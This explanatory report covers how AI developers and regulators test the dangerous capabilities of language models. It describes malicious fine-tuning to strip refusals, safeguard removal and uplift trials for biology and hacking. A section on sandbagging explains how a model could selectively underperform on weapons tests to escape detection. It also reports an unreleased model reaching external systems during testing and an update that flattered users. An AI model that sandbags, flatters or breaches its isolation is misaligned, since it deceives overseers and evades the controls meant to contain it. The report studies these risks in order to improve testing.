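| What the framework must describe | How the developer "approaches" thresholds and mitigations | "In detail" how the developer "handles" them | How the developer "approaches" them |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year from 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |

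The law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* describes the frameworks that New York and California require as identical. They cover the same topics, but New York requires developers to address them "in detail", which might matter. A regulator could argue that a threshold of "significant" help to "novices" isn't detailed enough without further explanation. New York can also fine a large developer up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, including for violations of the developer's own framework.

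Illinois was the first state to require independent audits (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*). Auditors will see unredacted documents and report on whether the company has substantially complied with the law's requirements. But NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) describes the audits as confirming that companies comply with "their own standards". An auditor could report that a company skipped fine-tuning it had promised to do, but the law sets no elicitation standard for deciding whether the company should have promised it.

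All three states require developers to describe how they incorporate national and international standards and industry best practices. Even voluntary official testing guidance could therefore gain some influence through a company's framework.

### Official testing guidance

The most detailed American guidance is *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), from NIST, the federal standards agency. It is the second draft of a guideline that NIST's AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, first issued in July 2024. NIST took comments until March 2025. *New NIST Guide Addresses Misuse Risks of Dual-Use AI Models*, a news article by Werner (2024), still called it a draft when updated in March 2026.

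The draft recommends that testers maximise a model's performance through prompts, scaffolds, fine-tuning or other means. If an attacker could put in more effort than they did, they should allow for the gap when interpreting the results. When red-teamers testing safeguards have fewer resources than attackers, a developer can compensate by giving them extra access to the model or an easier task.

An appendix on chemical and biological misuse distinguishes states from three kinds of non-state attacker: an organised violent group with some funding and perhaps access to facilities, an individual with advanced scientific expertise, and a lone actor or small group with little expertise or money. It suggests rating each by scientific skill, time, access to materials and ability to get the most out of a model. That last rating includes whether the attacker could fine-tune the model, get around its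 safeguards or steal its weights.

NIST also advises that participants in uplift studies should have the same expertise as the attackers they represent, and time to get used to the model. It adds that testers may want to look closely at "high-performing outliers", because these people may represent a significant risk even if the average improvement is modest. For example, if two of twenty novices produce excellent work with the model's help and the other eighteen barely improve, the average would hide the two strong results. This advice partly addresses how many novices must succeed, which company frameworks leave open, but the draft gives no percentage.

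Even here, the emphasis is often on beginners. The appendix suggests developers might focus "in particular" on how a model lowers barriers for less sophisticated actors. The draft takes its definition of a dual-use model from a 2023 executive order, whose examples include a model that substantially lowers the barrier to weapons of mass destruction for "non-experts". President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, within days of the draft's release.

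Britain's AI Security Institute has no regulation to enforce, but it has published a protocol for elicitation experiments and tested models itself. In pilot studies with its American counterpart, models did better on DNA and protein sequence tasks when they could use bioinformatics software and run code. A test without those tools would have understated what a trained biologist could get from the model.

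### A model that helps only experts

Suppose that five researchers with relevant doctorates and $2 million want to make a biological weapon that could kill thousands of people. Without AI they have a 10% chance of succeeding within two years. With a new model, which its developer sells through its own service, they have a 30% chance. A biology student's chance is practically zero either way. (All of these figures are invented.)

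If the developer has signed the EU Code and the model counts as one with systemic risk, the developer must assess the weapons risk before release. Tripling a team's chance of success plausibly lowers a barrier to entry. Because the Code mentions asymmetric impact, the developer would struggle to dismiss the risk on the grounds that very few people could use the model this way. It must estimate the probability and severity of the harm. If it finds the risk unacceptable, it must add safeguards, restrict the model or keep it off the market.

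But the developer might never find the risk. If its scenarios include only students, it can elicit the model very well and still not learn what a trained team could do with it. It might also write a scenario about experts but define its tiers by what novices can achieve, so the model would not reach those tiers. The AI Office could challenge either decision as inappropriate, but the Code does not explicitly require an expert scenario or set a probability of success at which the risk becomes unacceptable.

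In the three states, a developer that is large enough must publish a framework, follow it and summarise its assessments once these duties have begun, whatever its model can do. The model probably also creates a catastrophic risk as the laws define it, because advice that triples the chances of a team of five trained scientists is hard to call less than expert-level. But the laws don't specify how likely a disaster must be for the risk to be "material". If there is only one such team and a 1% chance that it will try, the model adds 0.2 percentage points to the chance of a successful attack. If five such teams are certain to try, it adds one expected success.

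The developer's own framework determines whether it must then address the risk, so the same model could create different legal duties for two companies in the same state. A company whose weapons threshold concerns only non-experts, as Amazon's did in 2025, could find that the model has not crossed it and therefore have no duty to add safeguards. A company that has promised safeguards against expert teams would have to provide them.

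The one backstop is that all three laws forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the company made them in good faith and they were reasonable. A developer that knew about the experts' results would risk breaking the law if it announced, based only on the students' failure on the test, that its model poses no catastrophic risk. It could still report truthfully that the model is below its novice threshold. Incident reporting would probably come too late to help, since misuse by such a team generally becomes reportable only once it has caused harm.

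The NIST draft handles the case best. Its list of attackers includes both organised groups and trained scientists, and it recommends uplift studies with participants who match them. It also recommends considering how much difference a model makes to each kind of attacker. The model's help would matter less if the team already had a 90% chance of success, but here it makes a large difference. The draft says that basic access restrictions and user verification can keep out unsophisticated actors, and that stronger security may be necessary if a developer identifies well-resourced ones. A developer that followed all this advice would probably discover the problem, but developers are free to ignore the advice.

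The result changes if the five experts are hackers. The EU Code still requires the developer to assess the risk from a model that significantly increases the impact of their attacks. The state laws count a cyberattack only if the model carries it out without meaningful human oversight, so a model that helps a skilled team that supervises each step would usually fall outside that part of the definition, however much damage the team could do.

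## How do testers estimate the most a skilled attacker could get from a model?

A developer can't hire real attackers to find out what experts could do with its model, so testers stand in for them. The testers usually work in stages, removing the model's refusals, giving it tools and a scaffold, letting it make many attempts, and, in the most thorough tests, training it further on the dangerous task itself. Each stage can raise the score a lot or not at all, depending on the subject.

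### Refusals, tools and scaffolds

A test can underestimate a model's ability if the model refuses to answer. OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss in August 2025, so anyone can download and retrain it. The released version scored 0% on a set of long questions about biological threats because it refused to answer them. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) retrained a copy that scored above the human expert level of about 20%, partly because it had stopped refusing and partly because it had improved at biology. Training the model only to stop refusing brought refusals close to zero and could leave its general ability intact.

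In cybersecurity, the same step added nothing, because gpt-oss had never refused the test tasks in the first place.

Tools and scaffolds can matter just as much. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers describe what AI can do, cites the testing organisation Apollo Research, which observed that models that fail a task without tools or a scaffold often succeed with them. For gpt-oss, web browsing and the removal of refusals accounted for most of the improvement in biology. But browsing was almost useless for hacking challenges. Even after training with a browser, the model made no attempt to use it 74% of the time, and browsing found something helpful only 4% of the time.

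More reasoning doesn't always improve a model's performance. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1 Pro did significantly worse on cybersecurity tests in its extended-reasoning mode than without it. Testers therefore have to try several set-ups to find the best one, rather than just switching everything on.

### Repeated attempts

If every attempt has the same independent chance *p* of success, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. When tasks differ in difficulty, putting their average success rate into this formula overestimates how many will be solved. Suppose the model has a 20% chance per attempt on half of the tasks and a 0.1% chance on the other half, for an average of about 10%. Twelve attempts would solve about 93% of the easier half and 1% of the harder half, or 47% overall, whereas the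 formula predicts 72% from the average. Most of the easier tasks are solved in the first few attempts, and after that progress is slow. Testers who want to know what a patient attacker could achieve therefore need to measure how the share of tasks solved rises with the number of attempts, at least far enough to extrapolate.

Testers also need to know what happens when an attempt fails. An attacker looking for flaws in a private copy of some software can fail hundreds of times without anyone noticing, but a failed attempt on a live network may raise the alarm. If each attempt has a 1% chance of succeeding and a 2% chance of getting the attacker caught, the attacker has at most a one-in-three chance of succeeding before being caught, however many attempts the budget allows.

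For multiple-choice questions, testers can have the model answer many times and take the most common answer. This favors the answer the model already tends to give, whether or not it is correct. On a question with two options, a majority vote over three answers raises the chance of being right to 65% if the model is right 60% of the time, but lowers it to 35% if the model is right 40% of the time. Wallace and colleagues found that extra votes did not improve gpt-oss's score on a test of practical biological know-how.

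### What OpenAI did with gpt-oss

The last stage, fine-tuning for the dangerous task, is the most expensive, and the gpt-oss study is the most detailed public example. OpenAI did the study because once a company releases a model's weights, it can't recall them, monitor their use or stop people from retraining the model. Other developers had mostly reported how often their open models refused unsafe requests, which shows little about what a determined attacker could make the models do.

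The study assumed an attacker with technical expertise, knowledge of machine learning, strong training infrastructure and the ability to collect specialist data. This attacker could spend millions of dollars on computing but could not build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch. To simulate the attacker, the researchers used OpenAI's best reinforcement-learning methods, which reward a model for good results. They called this procedure malicious fine-tuning. It is close to worst-case elicitation because few attackers would have methods as good as OpenAI's, though it assumes a limit on the attacker's budget.

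For biology, OpenAI retrained gpt-oss with a web browser and a mix of public, internal and specially made data. It compared the result with three other open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and with a helpful-only version of its own closed model, o3. The retrained gpt-oss was very good at answering written questions about biology but still fell short of human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. It beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four tests and did worse on the other three. On tests run with the non-profit SecureBio, it was about level with o3 on average and three to five points ahead of DeepSeek's model with browsing.

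The comparison with o3 mattered because OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its High threshold for biology. If gpt-oss was no better than o3 even after the most intensive training OpenAI could manage, it was probably below the threshold too. The margin may have been small, since OpenAI was by then treating a newer product, ChatGPT Agent, as High.

In cybersecurity, the researchers trained the model on 264 of the easier "capture the flag" challenges, in which the player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system to find a hidden piece of text. They kept the professional-level challenges for the final test. Performance on those improved by less than the margin of error, and o3 remained ahead. The models also had to break into five simulated networks, and none managed it without hints. Most of the retrained model's failures came from managing its time badly, struggling with its tools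 and giving up too early on promising approaches, problems that had little to do with hacking. Other elicitation methods added no more than four percentage points.

The researchers extrapolated from the results of repeated attempts and estimated that the model would need 367 tries per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. They thought a well-resourced attacker might manage that many tries offline, but that needing so many would probably deter anyone trying to stay hidden on a live system.

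OpenAI concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add a little to the biological capabilities of existing open models but would not substantially advance them. This conclusion contributed to its decision to release the model, as did threat models, safeguards and other evidence that the study did not try to weigh.

The researchers did not fine-tune the rival open models, so they probably underestimated what an attacker could get from them. This makes gpt-oss look like a bigger advance over them than it was. In a made-up example, gpt-oss scores 50 after fine-tuning and a rival scores 46 without it, so the release seems to add four points. If the rival would have scored 51 with the same fine-tuning, the release adds nothing on that test.

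The other feature, a moving baseline, works in the opposite direction, because many small steps can add up to a large one. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge this problem and advise developers to also consider absolute risk.

The results are also more than a year old. OpenAI has since treated GPT-5.5 as High in both biology and cybersecurity, and that model solves almost all of the professional hacking challenges that gpt-oss struggled with. The study's method is still useful, but its finding that gpt-oss was no better than o3 is weak evidence of how an open model released today compares with the frontier.

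### Lower bounds and upper bounds

If testers fail to get a model to complete a task, they learn only that the methods they tried did not work. Wallace and colleagues list several methods they did not try, including more elaborate scaffolds, combinations of different models and larger sets of specialist data. A real attacker might use one of these, so the best score in a test is normally a lower bound on the best score anyone could get.

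If testers run twenty noisy experiments and report the highest score, part of that score may be luck, so even the lower bound may be too high. The bound also applies only to the test task. A model that answers laboratory questions well may be less useful to someone doing laboratory work, so a high score doesn't establish a minimum level of real-world danger.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* quotes OpenAI's framework, which describes any one-time elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling". Zach Stein-Perlman objected in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that "the whole point is to upper-bound capabilities". OpenAI's description is accurate, but Stein-Perlman is right about what the tests are for. A company that releases a model with light safeguards because of its test results is relying on them to show that the model is safely below a threshold,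 but a lower bound can only show that a model has crossed one.

To treat a test result as an upper bound, a developer has to argue that no method available to the attacker would work better than the best one the testers tried. This mostly means comparing the testers' skill, labour, computing power and access to the model with the attacker's, and the argument is much easier to make for some attackers than others. Wallace and colleagues point out that assembling some of their biology data took more expertise than a novice would probably have. Their score may therefore be an upper bound on what a novice could get from gpt-oss, but only a lower bound on what a government could.

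The argument also holds only while the situation stays the same. If the developer hosts the model on its own servers, it can repeat the tests as scaffolds and training methods improve, and tighten its safeguards if the scores rise. A developer that releases the weights has to make one estimate that covers every technique anyone will invent while people still use the model.

The Frontier Model Forum suggests that developers leave a margin for better elicitation techniques, or treat a result as valid only for a limited time. If a new model is only a modest improvement on earlier ones, testers may be able to use the earlier models to estimate how much extra elicitation would add. Suppose the new model's best score is 22%, the threshold is 50%, and extra elicitation has never added more than 15 points to any similar model. An estimate of 37% would leave some room below the threshold. If extra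 elicitation had once added 30 points, the estimate would be 52%, and testers could not rule out that the model was over the threshold. Britain's AI Security Institute thinks elicitation experiments may also help forecast what future models can do, because a capability that takes great effort to elicit from one model may be easy to elicit from a later one.

These methods make testers less likely to underestimate what a model could do, as does testing a helpful-only model or directly altering a model's internal workings. But no established method yet gives a high-confidence estimate of the worst a model could do.

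### When the model itself may hold back

Even if no attacker uses the model better than the testers did, something in real use might bring out behaviour that no test triggered. This could happen without anyone modifying the model or building anything around it. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI's tests reportedly missed how readily an update to GPT-4o would flatter users and affirm harmful beliefs.

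Testers use similar elicitation techniques to estimate the most a human attacker could get from a model and how dangerously the model might behave in real use, but the reasons for trusting the two results are different. Testers need to be better than the attacker to put an upper bound on what the attacker could do. For real use, they need a version of the model that behaves at least as dangerously in the test as the real one might outside it, which hiring more skilled testers doesn't guarantee.

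The main worry is sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could. A model might recognise a weapons test and hold back, then give full help to an attacker whose request looks like ordinary research. The test would then understate what the attacker could get, even if the testers were far more skilled than the attacker.

Fine-tuning can remove sandbagging because it rewards the model for doing well, but only if the model also holds back during training. Suppose a developer has ten dangerous tasks, trains the model on five and tests it on the other five. If the model holds back on all ten, training has a good chance of correcting it. But if it holds back on only one especially important task, and that task is in the test half, training never penalises the behaviour and the model still scores low on that task.

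The training signal has to be good enough, too. A model that learns by copying human demonstrations may perform only at a human level on a task it could have done better in its own way. AI agents already work differently from people. On one set of research-engineering tasks, agents checked their scores about eight times as often as human participants did. Rewarding results instead of imitation avoids that limit, but the model may still never find its best strategy during training.

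Developers can also look for possible signs of sandbagging in a model's results, such as a sudden drop below the trend set by its predecessors, or good performance on hard questions and bad performance on easy ones. Google DeepMind ran automated checks for sandbagging across all its risk areas, and its staff read some transcripts to see whether the model had noticed it was being tested. OpenAI had Apollo Research test GPT-5.5 for sandbagging and other kinds of deception. Such checks make it less likely that a model is hiding an ability, but a model that holds back rarely and selectively would be the hardest to catch.

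### What companies report

In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute compared what eight companies had published about their elicitation methods. Three described some methods and five mentioned none. When the institute updated the comparison in July 2026, it added the French company Mistral, and five of the nine companies described at least one method.

| Developer | November 2025 | July 2026 |
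|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.5: extra computation, scaffolds, tools, repeated prompting, helpful-only models | Claude Opus 4.7: extra computation, repeated attempts, scaffolds, tools, helpful-only models |
| OpenAI | GPT-5: repeated attempts and tools; helpful-only models, scaffolds and prompting "where relevant" | GPT-5.5: repeated attempts, scaffolds, tools; outside testers received versions that refuse less |
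| Google DeepMind | Gemini 2.5 Pro: scaffolds, tools, repeated attempts, prompting | Gemini 3.1 Pro: extended reasoning, scaffolds, tools, conversations over several turns |
| Meta | Llama 4: none mentioned | Muse Spark: repeated attempts, scaffolds, tools, helpful-only models |
| xAI | Grok 4: none mentioned | Grok 4.1: versions without safeguards |
| DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud | None mentioned | None mentioned |
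| Mistral | Not included | None mentioned |

Meta changed the most. It reported results for up to thirty attempts on some hacking challenges, and it gave the model a full set of standard security tools. The 2026 comparison uses evidence up to 3 June, so it leaves out models released since then.

A list of methods is weak evidence of how hard testers tried. A company can report using a scaffold that isn't very good, or make a serious effort and not publish it. The methods are also sometimes taken from a report on an earlier model, as are most of those in the table for Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose documentation refers readers to the report on its predecessor, Gemini 3 Pro.

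Still, neither comparison lists fine-tuning on a specific dangerous task for any company's flagship model, even though the EU's Code of Practice names fine-tuning as an example of a state-of-the-art method. The gpt-oss study also shows that at least one company knows how to do it.

Steven Adler, who previously led dangerous-capability testing at OpenAI according to his Lawfare author page, argues in *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models* that developers underestimate risk because they don't test versions trained to show how far a particular dangerous ability can be pushed. He writes that only OpenAI has committed to testing such versions, and that there is limited public evidence that it does. A reader who helped start dangerous-capability testing in 2022 commented that colleagues had all expected it to include fine-tuning eventually.

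Another reader replied that the most capable version of a model doesn't exist yet at release, because people keep building better scaffolds. Adler agreed but said that companies sometimes already have in-house versions specialised for a domain, and don't seem to test even those. Asking companies to test these versions is a more modest demand than asking for a full malicious fine-tuning study, and it is harder for them to refuse.

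### Cost and realism

Tests on this scale may cost too much to run on every model. To match an attacker with millions of dollars of computing, testers need a comparable budget and specialists to prepare the data. The Frontier Model Forum describes a cheaper sequence. Developers first compare a new model with an older one they have already judged safe. If the new model is clearly weaker, they can stop. If not, they test whether it has the specific skills that experts think attackers need but lack, and only then simulate large parts of an attack.

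This is a reasonable way to ration effort, provided that the tests that take the most work are used where they could change a decision. OpenAI already treats GPT-5.5 as High in biology, so eliciting slightly more capability would not change that rating, although it might show that the model was closer to Critical. A stronger test is more useful when a company says its model is below a threshold. Google DeepMind placed Gemini 3.1 Pro below its first threshold for CBRN weapons, and the Future of Life Institute's list for that model includes neither a helpful-only version nor task-specific fine-tuning. Google may have used both without saying so, but outsiders can't tell from the published record how much either would have added.

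Companies can also object that testing a specially trained version of a model exaggerates the danger from someone who can reach the model only through a chat window and so can't retrain it. This is a good objection for a closed model if its developer sells no fine-tuning service and can keep the weights from being stolen. It fails for open weights, and it is weaker when the concern is attackers who might steal a model than when the concern is students. The Frontier Model Forum suggests sorting a model's failures by how an attacker might deal with them. Some come from a poor prompt or a broken tool, which almost anyone could fix. Others could be overcome only by particular attackers in particular circumstances, and some reflect a real limit of the model. Testers who lump these together may dismiss an easily fixed failure or worry about an ability that no plausible attacker could reach.

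Anthropic experimented with reducing Claude Opus 4.7's hacking ability during training. If a little fine-tuning would restore that ability, a test of the weakened model shows what customers can do with it, but not what someone who stole its weights could do.

Better elicitation doesn't help much if the test is too easy or too unlike the real task. Claude Opus 4.7 solved 96% of the challenges in one well-known hacking benchmark at the first attempt, so a stronger method could hardly have raised its score. OpenAI therefore also gave GPT-5.5 large amounts of computing power to look for flaws in widely used, well-defended software. The model made meaningful progress but couldn't produce a complete working attack on its own, so OpenAI placed it below Critical. That result is better evidence of what a skilled attacker could do with the model than another high score on contest problems would be.

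Realistic tests can be dangerous. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that in August 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model reached external systems during internal cybersecurity testing. OpenAI responded by tightening its isolation of research systems, pausing its largest planned reinforcement-learning run and starting work on another version of its framework. But isolation can make tests underestimate what an attacker could do. Meta ran its sensitive chemical and biological tests of Muse Spark on a sealed-off cluster without the external tools a skilled attacker would give the model, and it described the results as a lower-bound estimate for that reason.

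## How much do novices and ordinary users get from the same models?

Researchers run uplift trials to find out what a beginner could do with a model, because a red team's score doesn't show this. In these trials, some people get the model, others don't, and both groups attempt a task that stands in for a dangerous one. Beginners with the models of 2025 did several times better at written and computer-based biology tasks than beginners who had only the internet, but at best slightly better in a real laboratory.

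### How an uplift trial works

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest laboratory trial so far, which took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. Their research group, Active Site, recruited 153 people with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant laboratory methods. Most were undergraduates and half came from biological fields, so they were not representative of the public.

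An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 participants to use AI models and 76 to work without them. If participants had chosen for themselves, the keener or more capable ones might have picked AI, making the models look more helpful than they were. With random assignment, the groups differ in these traits only by chance.

The comparison group could use search engines, videos, textbooks and scientific databases, but the researchers blocked all known chatbots, including the AI summaries on search pages. The trial therefore measured what access to a model added to these tools. If the comparison group had no tools, the measured benefit would also include everything a novice could have found on Wikipedia. Neither group could ask other people for help, although a real attacker might.

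The researchers fixed the main outcome in advance, so they couldn't pick whichever result looked best afterwards. Two couriers collected the samples and mixed the groups together, and the staff who assessed them did not know who had used AI. Each task had exact criteria. For example, one required participants to grow human cells through three rounds, with at least 85% of the cells alive in the last two.

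Most trials report an average, which can hide the high-performing outliers that NIST's draft guideline mentions. An average can also double without anyone finishing the task. The best individual result, however, depends on one person, who might have done as well without the model, and it tends to rise as more people take part.

### Written plans and computer-based tasks

The first trials found little benefit from using AI. In a 2023 experiment, the research organisation RAND had 15 teams plan a biological attack, some with AI models and some with only the web. OpenAI gave research tasks to 100 people, half of them biologists with doctorates and half students. Vaccaro and colleagues calculate an uplift ratio of 0.94 for RAND's study, meaning the teams with AI did slightly worse, and 1.15 for OpenAI's. Neither difference was statistically significant, and the models were far weaker than those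 of 2025.

Anthropic later ran several trials on planning how to acquire a biological weapon, which it describes in *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025). Participants had up to two days to write a plan, using either basic internet resources alone or those resources plus Claude with its safeguards removed. Biodefence experts graded the plans against a detailed rubric. According to Gupta and colleagues, participants using Claude Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as the internet-only group, and those using the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 scored 1.70 times as high. Vaccaro and colleagues list only the Opus 4 result as significant.

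The figure of about 2.5 is a ratio of scores on a rubric, so it does not mean that Claude made a successful attack 2.5 times as likely. If a plan needs ten correct steps and the model raises the number of correct steps from two to five, the score is 2.5 times as high but the plan still fails. Anthropic reported that the assisted plans contained substantially fewer critical failures, which is more relevant than the total score. The ratio also seems to vary a lot from trial to trial. Anthropic's report on Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave a ratio of 2.1 for that model, but its report on Claude 4 gave only 1.5 for it.

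The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found a similar pattern when it asked non-experts to write laboratory instructions for recovering a virus. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, people using frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol compared with people using only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). An odds ratio can exaggerate the change in people's chances of success. If 10% of the internet group had succeeded, 4.7 times the odds would mean 34% of the AI group did, and if 50% had succeeded, it would mean 82%.

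*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that novices' accuracy was about 5% without AI and just over 17% with it, or about 3.4 times as high. The paper describes novices with AI as 4.16 times more accurate, the best-known number in this literature, but that figure is an odds ratio.

Researchers from Scale AI, SecureBio and several universities tested novices on eight sets of difficult biology tasks, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. One group could use several AI models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. On a test of practical virology, novices scored 28% with AI and 5% without, while experts who had the internet but no AI scored 22%. Novices with AI beat the experts on three of the four tests that had an expert comparison.

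The sample was weaker than the headline result suggests. Ten people without a scientific background did the written and multiple-choice tasks, alternating between working with and without AI. Another 47, who had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program, did the long coding tasks, usually one each. The written results therefore rest on many answers from very few people. Some participants had also tested language models before. Results from ten such people can show that large gains are possible, but they are a poor guide to how common they would be.

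### Laboratory work and hacking

In the Active Site trial, participants spent up to 39 four-hour sessions on tasks that together model making a virus from its genetic sequence. They used a harmless virus, and nobody told them which protocols or materials they needed. The main outcome was whether they completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

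This result surprised most of the experts and professional-standard forecasters the researchers consulted, who had expected 27% of the AI group and 12% of the internet group to succeed. But with so few successes, the trial could not measure the effect precisely. The data are compatible with AI cutting the success rate to a quarter or raising it 2.6-fold.

People with AI did better on some parts of the work. In cell culture, 69% of them succeeded, compared with 55% of the internet group, and they succeeded about six days sooner on average. When Hong and colleagues divided the tasks into 22 steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. They also pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI would make a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task like these, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this pooled analysis after seeing how few people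 finished, so it is weaker evidence than the main result, but it fits with people with AI getting further without finishing.

Two earlier laboratory trials were too small to support firm conclusions. Anthropic's 2024 pilot had eight participants and found no uplift, partly because everyone did surprisingly well at the basic protocols. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes a pilot with two groups of five. The results tended to favour the AI group, but the pilot's main purpose was to test whether such trials were feasible.

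AISI also reports that novices in its internal studies could succeed at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help, and that those who used it more were more likely to succeed. Active Site found no such relationship in cell culture. In both cases participants chose how much to use the model, so neither finding shows whether using it more affects success.

AI's benefit was also modest in hacking, which requires no lab work. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with 157 people, which AISI commissioned and RAND ran between September 2025 and January 2026. Participants attempted three complete attack chains. On the easiest, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 points for people with technical skills. Hardly anyone completed the harder chains, with or without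 AI, and most of the differences were not statistically significant.

Novices gained most on the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues suggest that AI gave the novices some basic skills, the motivation to continue, or both. In the laboratory, AI similarly helped people start tasks and move through the early steps.

### Why people get less than the model can give

The clearest measurement of the gap between what a model can do alone and what people achieve with it comes from medicine. In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, Bean and colleagues (2025) asked 1,298 members of the British public to read descriptions of medical problems, identify a relevant condition and decide what kind of care to seek. Some used one of three AI models, and the rest used whatever they would normally use at home.

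Given the descriptions directly, the models identified a relevant condition 94.9% of the time. People using the same models did so less than 34.5% of the time, no better than the comparison group. The models chose the right level of care 56.3% of the time, and their users did so less than 44.2% of the time. The models could provide correct medical information that did not reach the users' final answers.

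Zhang and colleagues found a smaller gap in biology. Vaccaro and colleagues propose a way to express it, the synergy ratio:

S = (score of people with the model) / (the higher of people alone and the model alone)

An *S* below 1 means adding a person made the result worse. On a molecular biology test, novices with AI scored 25% and models alone scored 49%, so *S* is about 0.5. On Humanity's Last Exam, a broad set of expert-level questions, novices with AI scored 28% and the best model alone scored 21%, so *S* is about 1.3. But some participants found questions from that exam posted online, which may have inflated their scores.

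Part of the gap comes from what people include in their questions. In the medical trial, many users left out symptoms that the model needed. In the Active Site trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph of the cells might have helped the model find the problem. Skill with AI can also matter in other settings. *Task Expansion with Generative AI* (Brosch, Langer and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that gave AI to a random subset of 673 German IT apprentices. Access to AI raised performance on tasks beyond their training by 26 to 31 percentage points, and apprentices who knew more about AI generally gained more.

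People may also fail to recognise a good answer. In the medical trial, the models mentioned a relevant condition in most conversations, but users often left it out of their final answers. Zhang and colleagues found that novices did better when they deferred more to the model. But deferring helps only when the model is right, and novices can't easily tell when it is. Even when the novices with AI said they were completely certain, they were right only about 45% of the time.

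Wrong advice explains some of the laboratory result. Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reanalysed the Active Site participants' conversations and notebooks. To assemble the DNA, participants first had to choose the right fragments and method, which they could do entirely on a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right materials, but many of them had requested several fragments and then used the wrong ones.

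Of the 77 people in the AI group, 60 requested any materials, 33 used the right fragments in their last attempt, 29 also used the right method, and 12 succeeded. The success rate was therefore 41% among people who began the laboratory step with a workable design, compared with 16% overall. Those 29 people may have been more capable to begin with, so better advice might not have raised everyone else's success rate to 41%. Still, the models often gave bad advice on a step where they should have been most useful.

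In the same figures, 17 of the 77 never requested materials for the DNA task, and others gave up or ran out of time later. A benchmark that tests a model on its own doesn't measure this dropout. Between the second and eighth weeks, participants who had the AI became less convinced that it helped, while those without it became more convinced that it would have.

Physical skill matters as well. Seventeen of the 29 people with a workable design still failed, though clumsy technique can't be distinguished from other mistakes in the records. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show how to handle cells and what healthy ones look like. Researchers disagree about how much of a barrier the lack of such hands-on knowledge is.

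### Why trials may understate the risk

Participants in a trial are usually less persistent than a committed attacker would be. Active Site gave novices eight weeks, whereas Anthropic's former definition of a novice threshold allowed up to a year. It also banned them from studying the tasks outside the sessions. Most participants in the written part of Zhang and colleagues' study were staff on hourly pay with no bonus for good answers. An attacker could work every evening for months, or recruit a friend who knows how to culture cells. (Many would-be attackers may also be less patient than Active Site's volunteers, who attended 37 of 39 sessions on average.)

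The models and safeguards differed between the main trials:

| Trial | Participants | Newest models | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, weapons planning | Number not published | Claude Opus 4 | Removed |
| Zhang and colleagues, computer-based biology | 57 | Claude Opus 4, from halfway through | On |
| Hong and colleagues, laboratory biology | 153 | GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, near the end | Safety classifiers off |
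| Aguirre and colleagues, hacking | 157 | GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 | On |

In the hacking trial, half of the participants with AI met at least one refusal, and 40% of those had to ask three or more follow-up questions. The trial is therefore better evidence of what novices can do with the public product than of what they can do with a jailbreak. Zhang and colleagues report that 89.6% of their AI users had little difficulty with safeguards, but that figure counts people who gave no indication of difficulty, and some may have had difficulty without mentioning it.

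All of these models are now old. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled the Active Site novices, and handle badly written prompts much better. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, concludes that the underlying model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. The laboratory trial is not evidence against that judgement, because no participant used a model nearly as capable.

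Better scaffolds may also appear only after a trial has ended, as one of the people who ran the Active Site trial notes in a post for METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models. The writer adds that nobody yet knows whether such trials over- or underestimate real-world effects. Active Site gave participants a stocked laboratory, simplified the DNA task and let them work on the steps separately. An attacker would have to find the space, equipment and materials, then make every step work in sequence.

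Small samples can miss rare successes. If 1% of novices could complete a dangerous task with a model's help, the chance that nobody succeeds in a randomly chosen group of 75, about the size of each group in the Active Site trial, would be 0.99⁷⁵, or about 47%. A trial would need 299 people in the group to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success.

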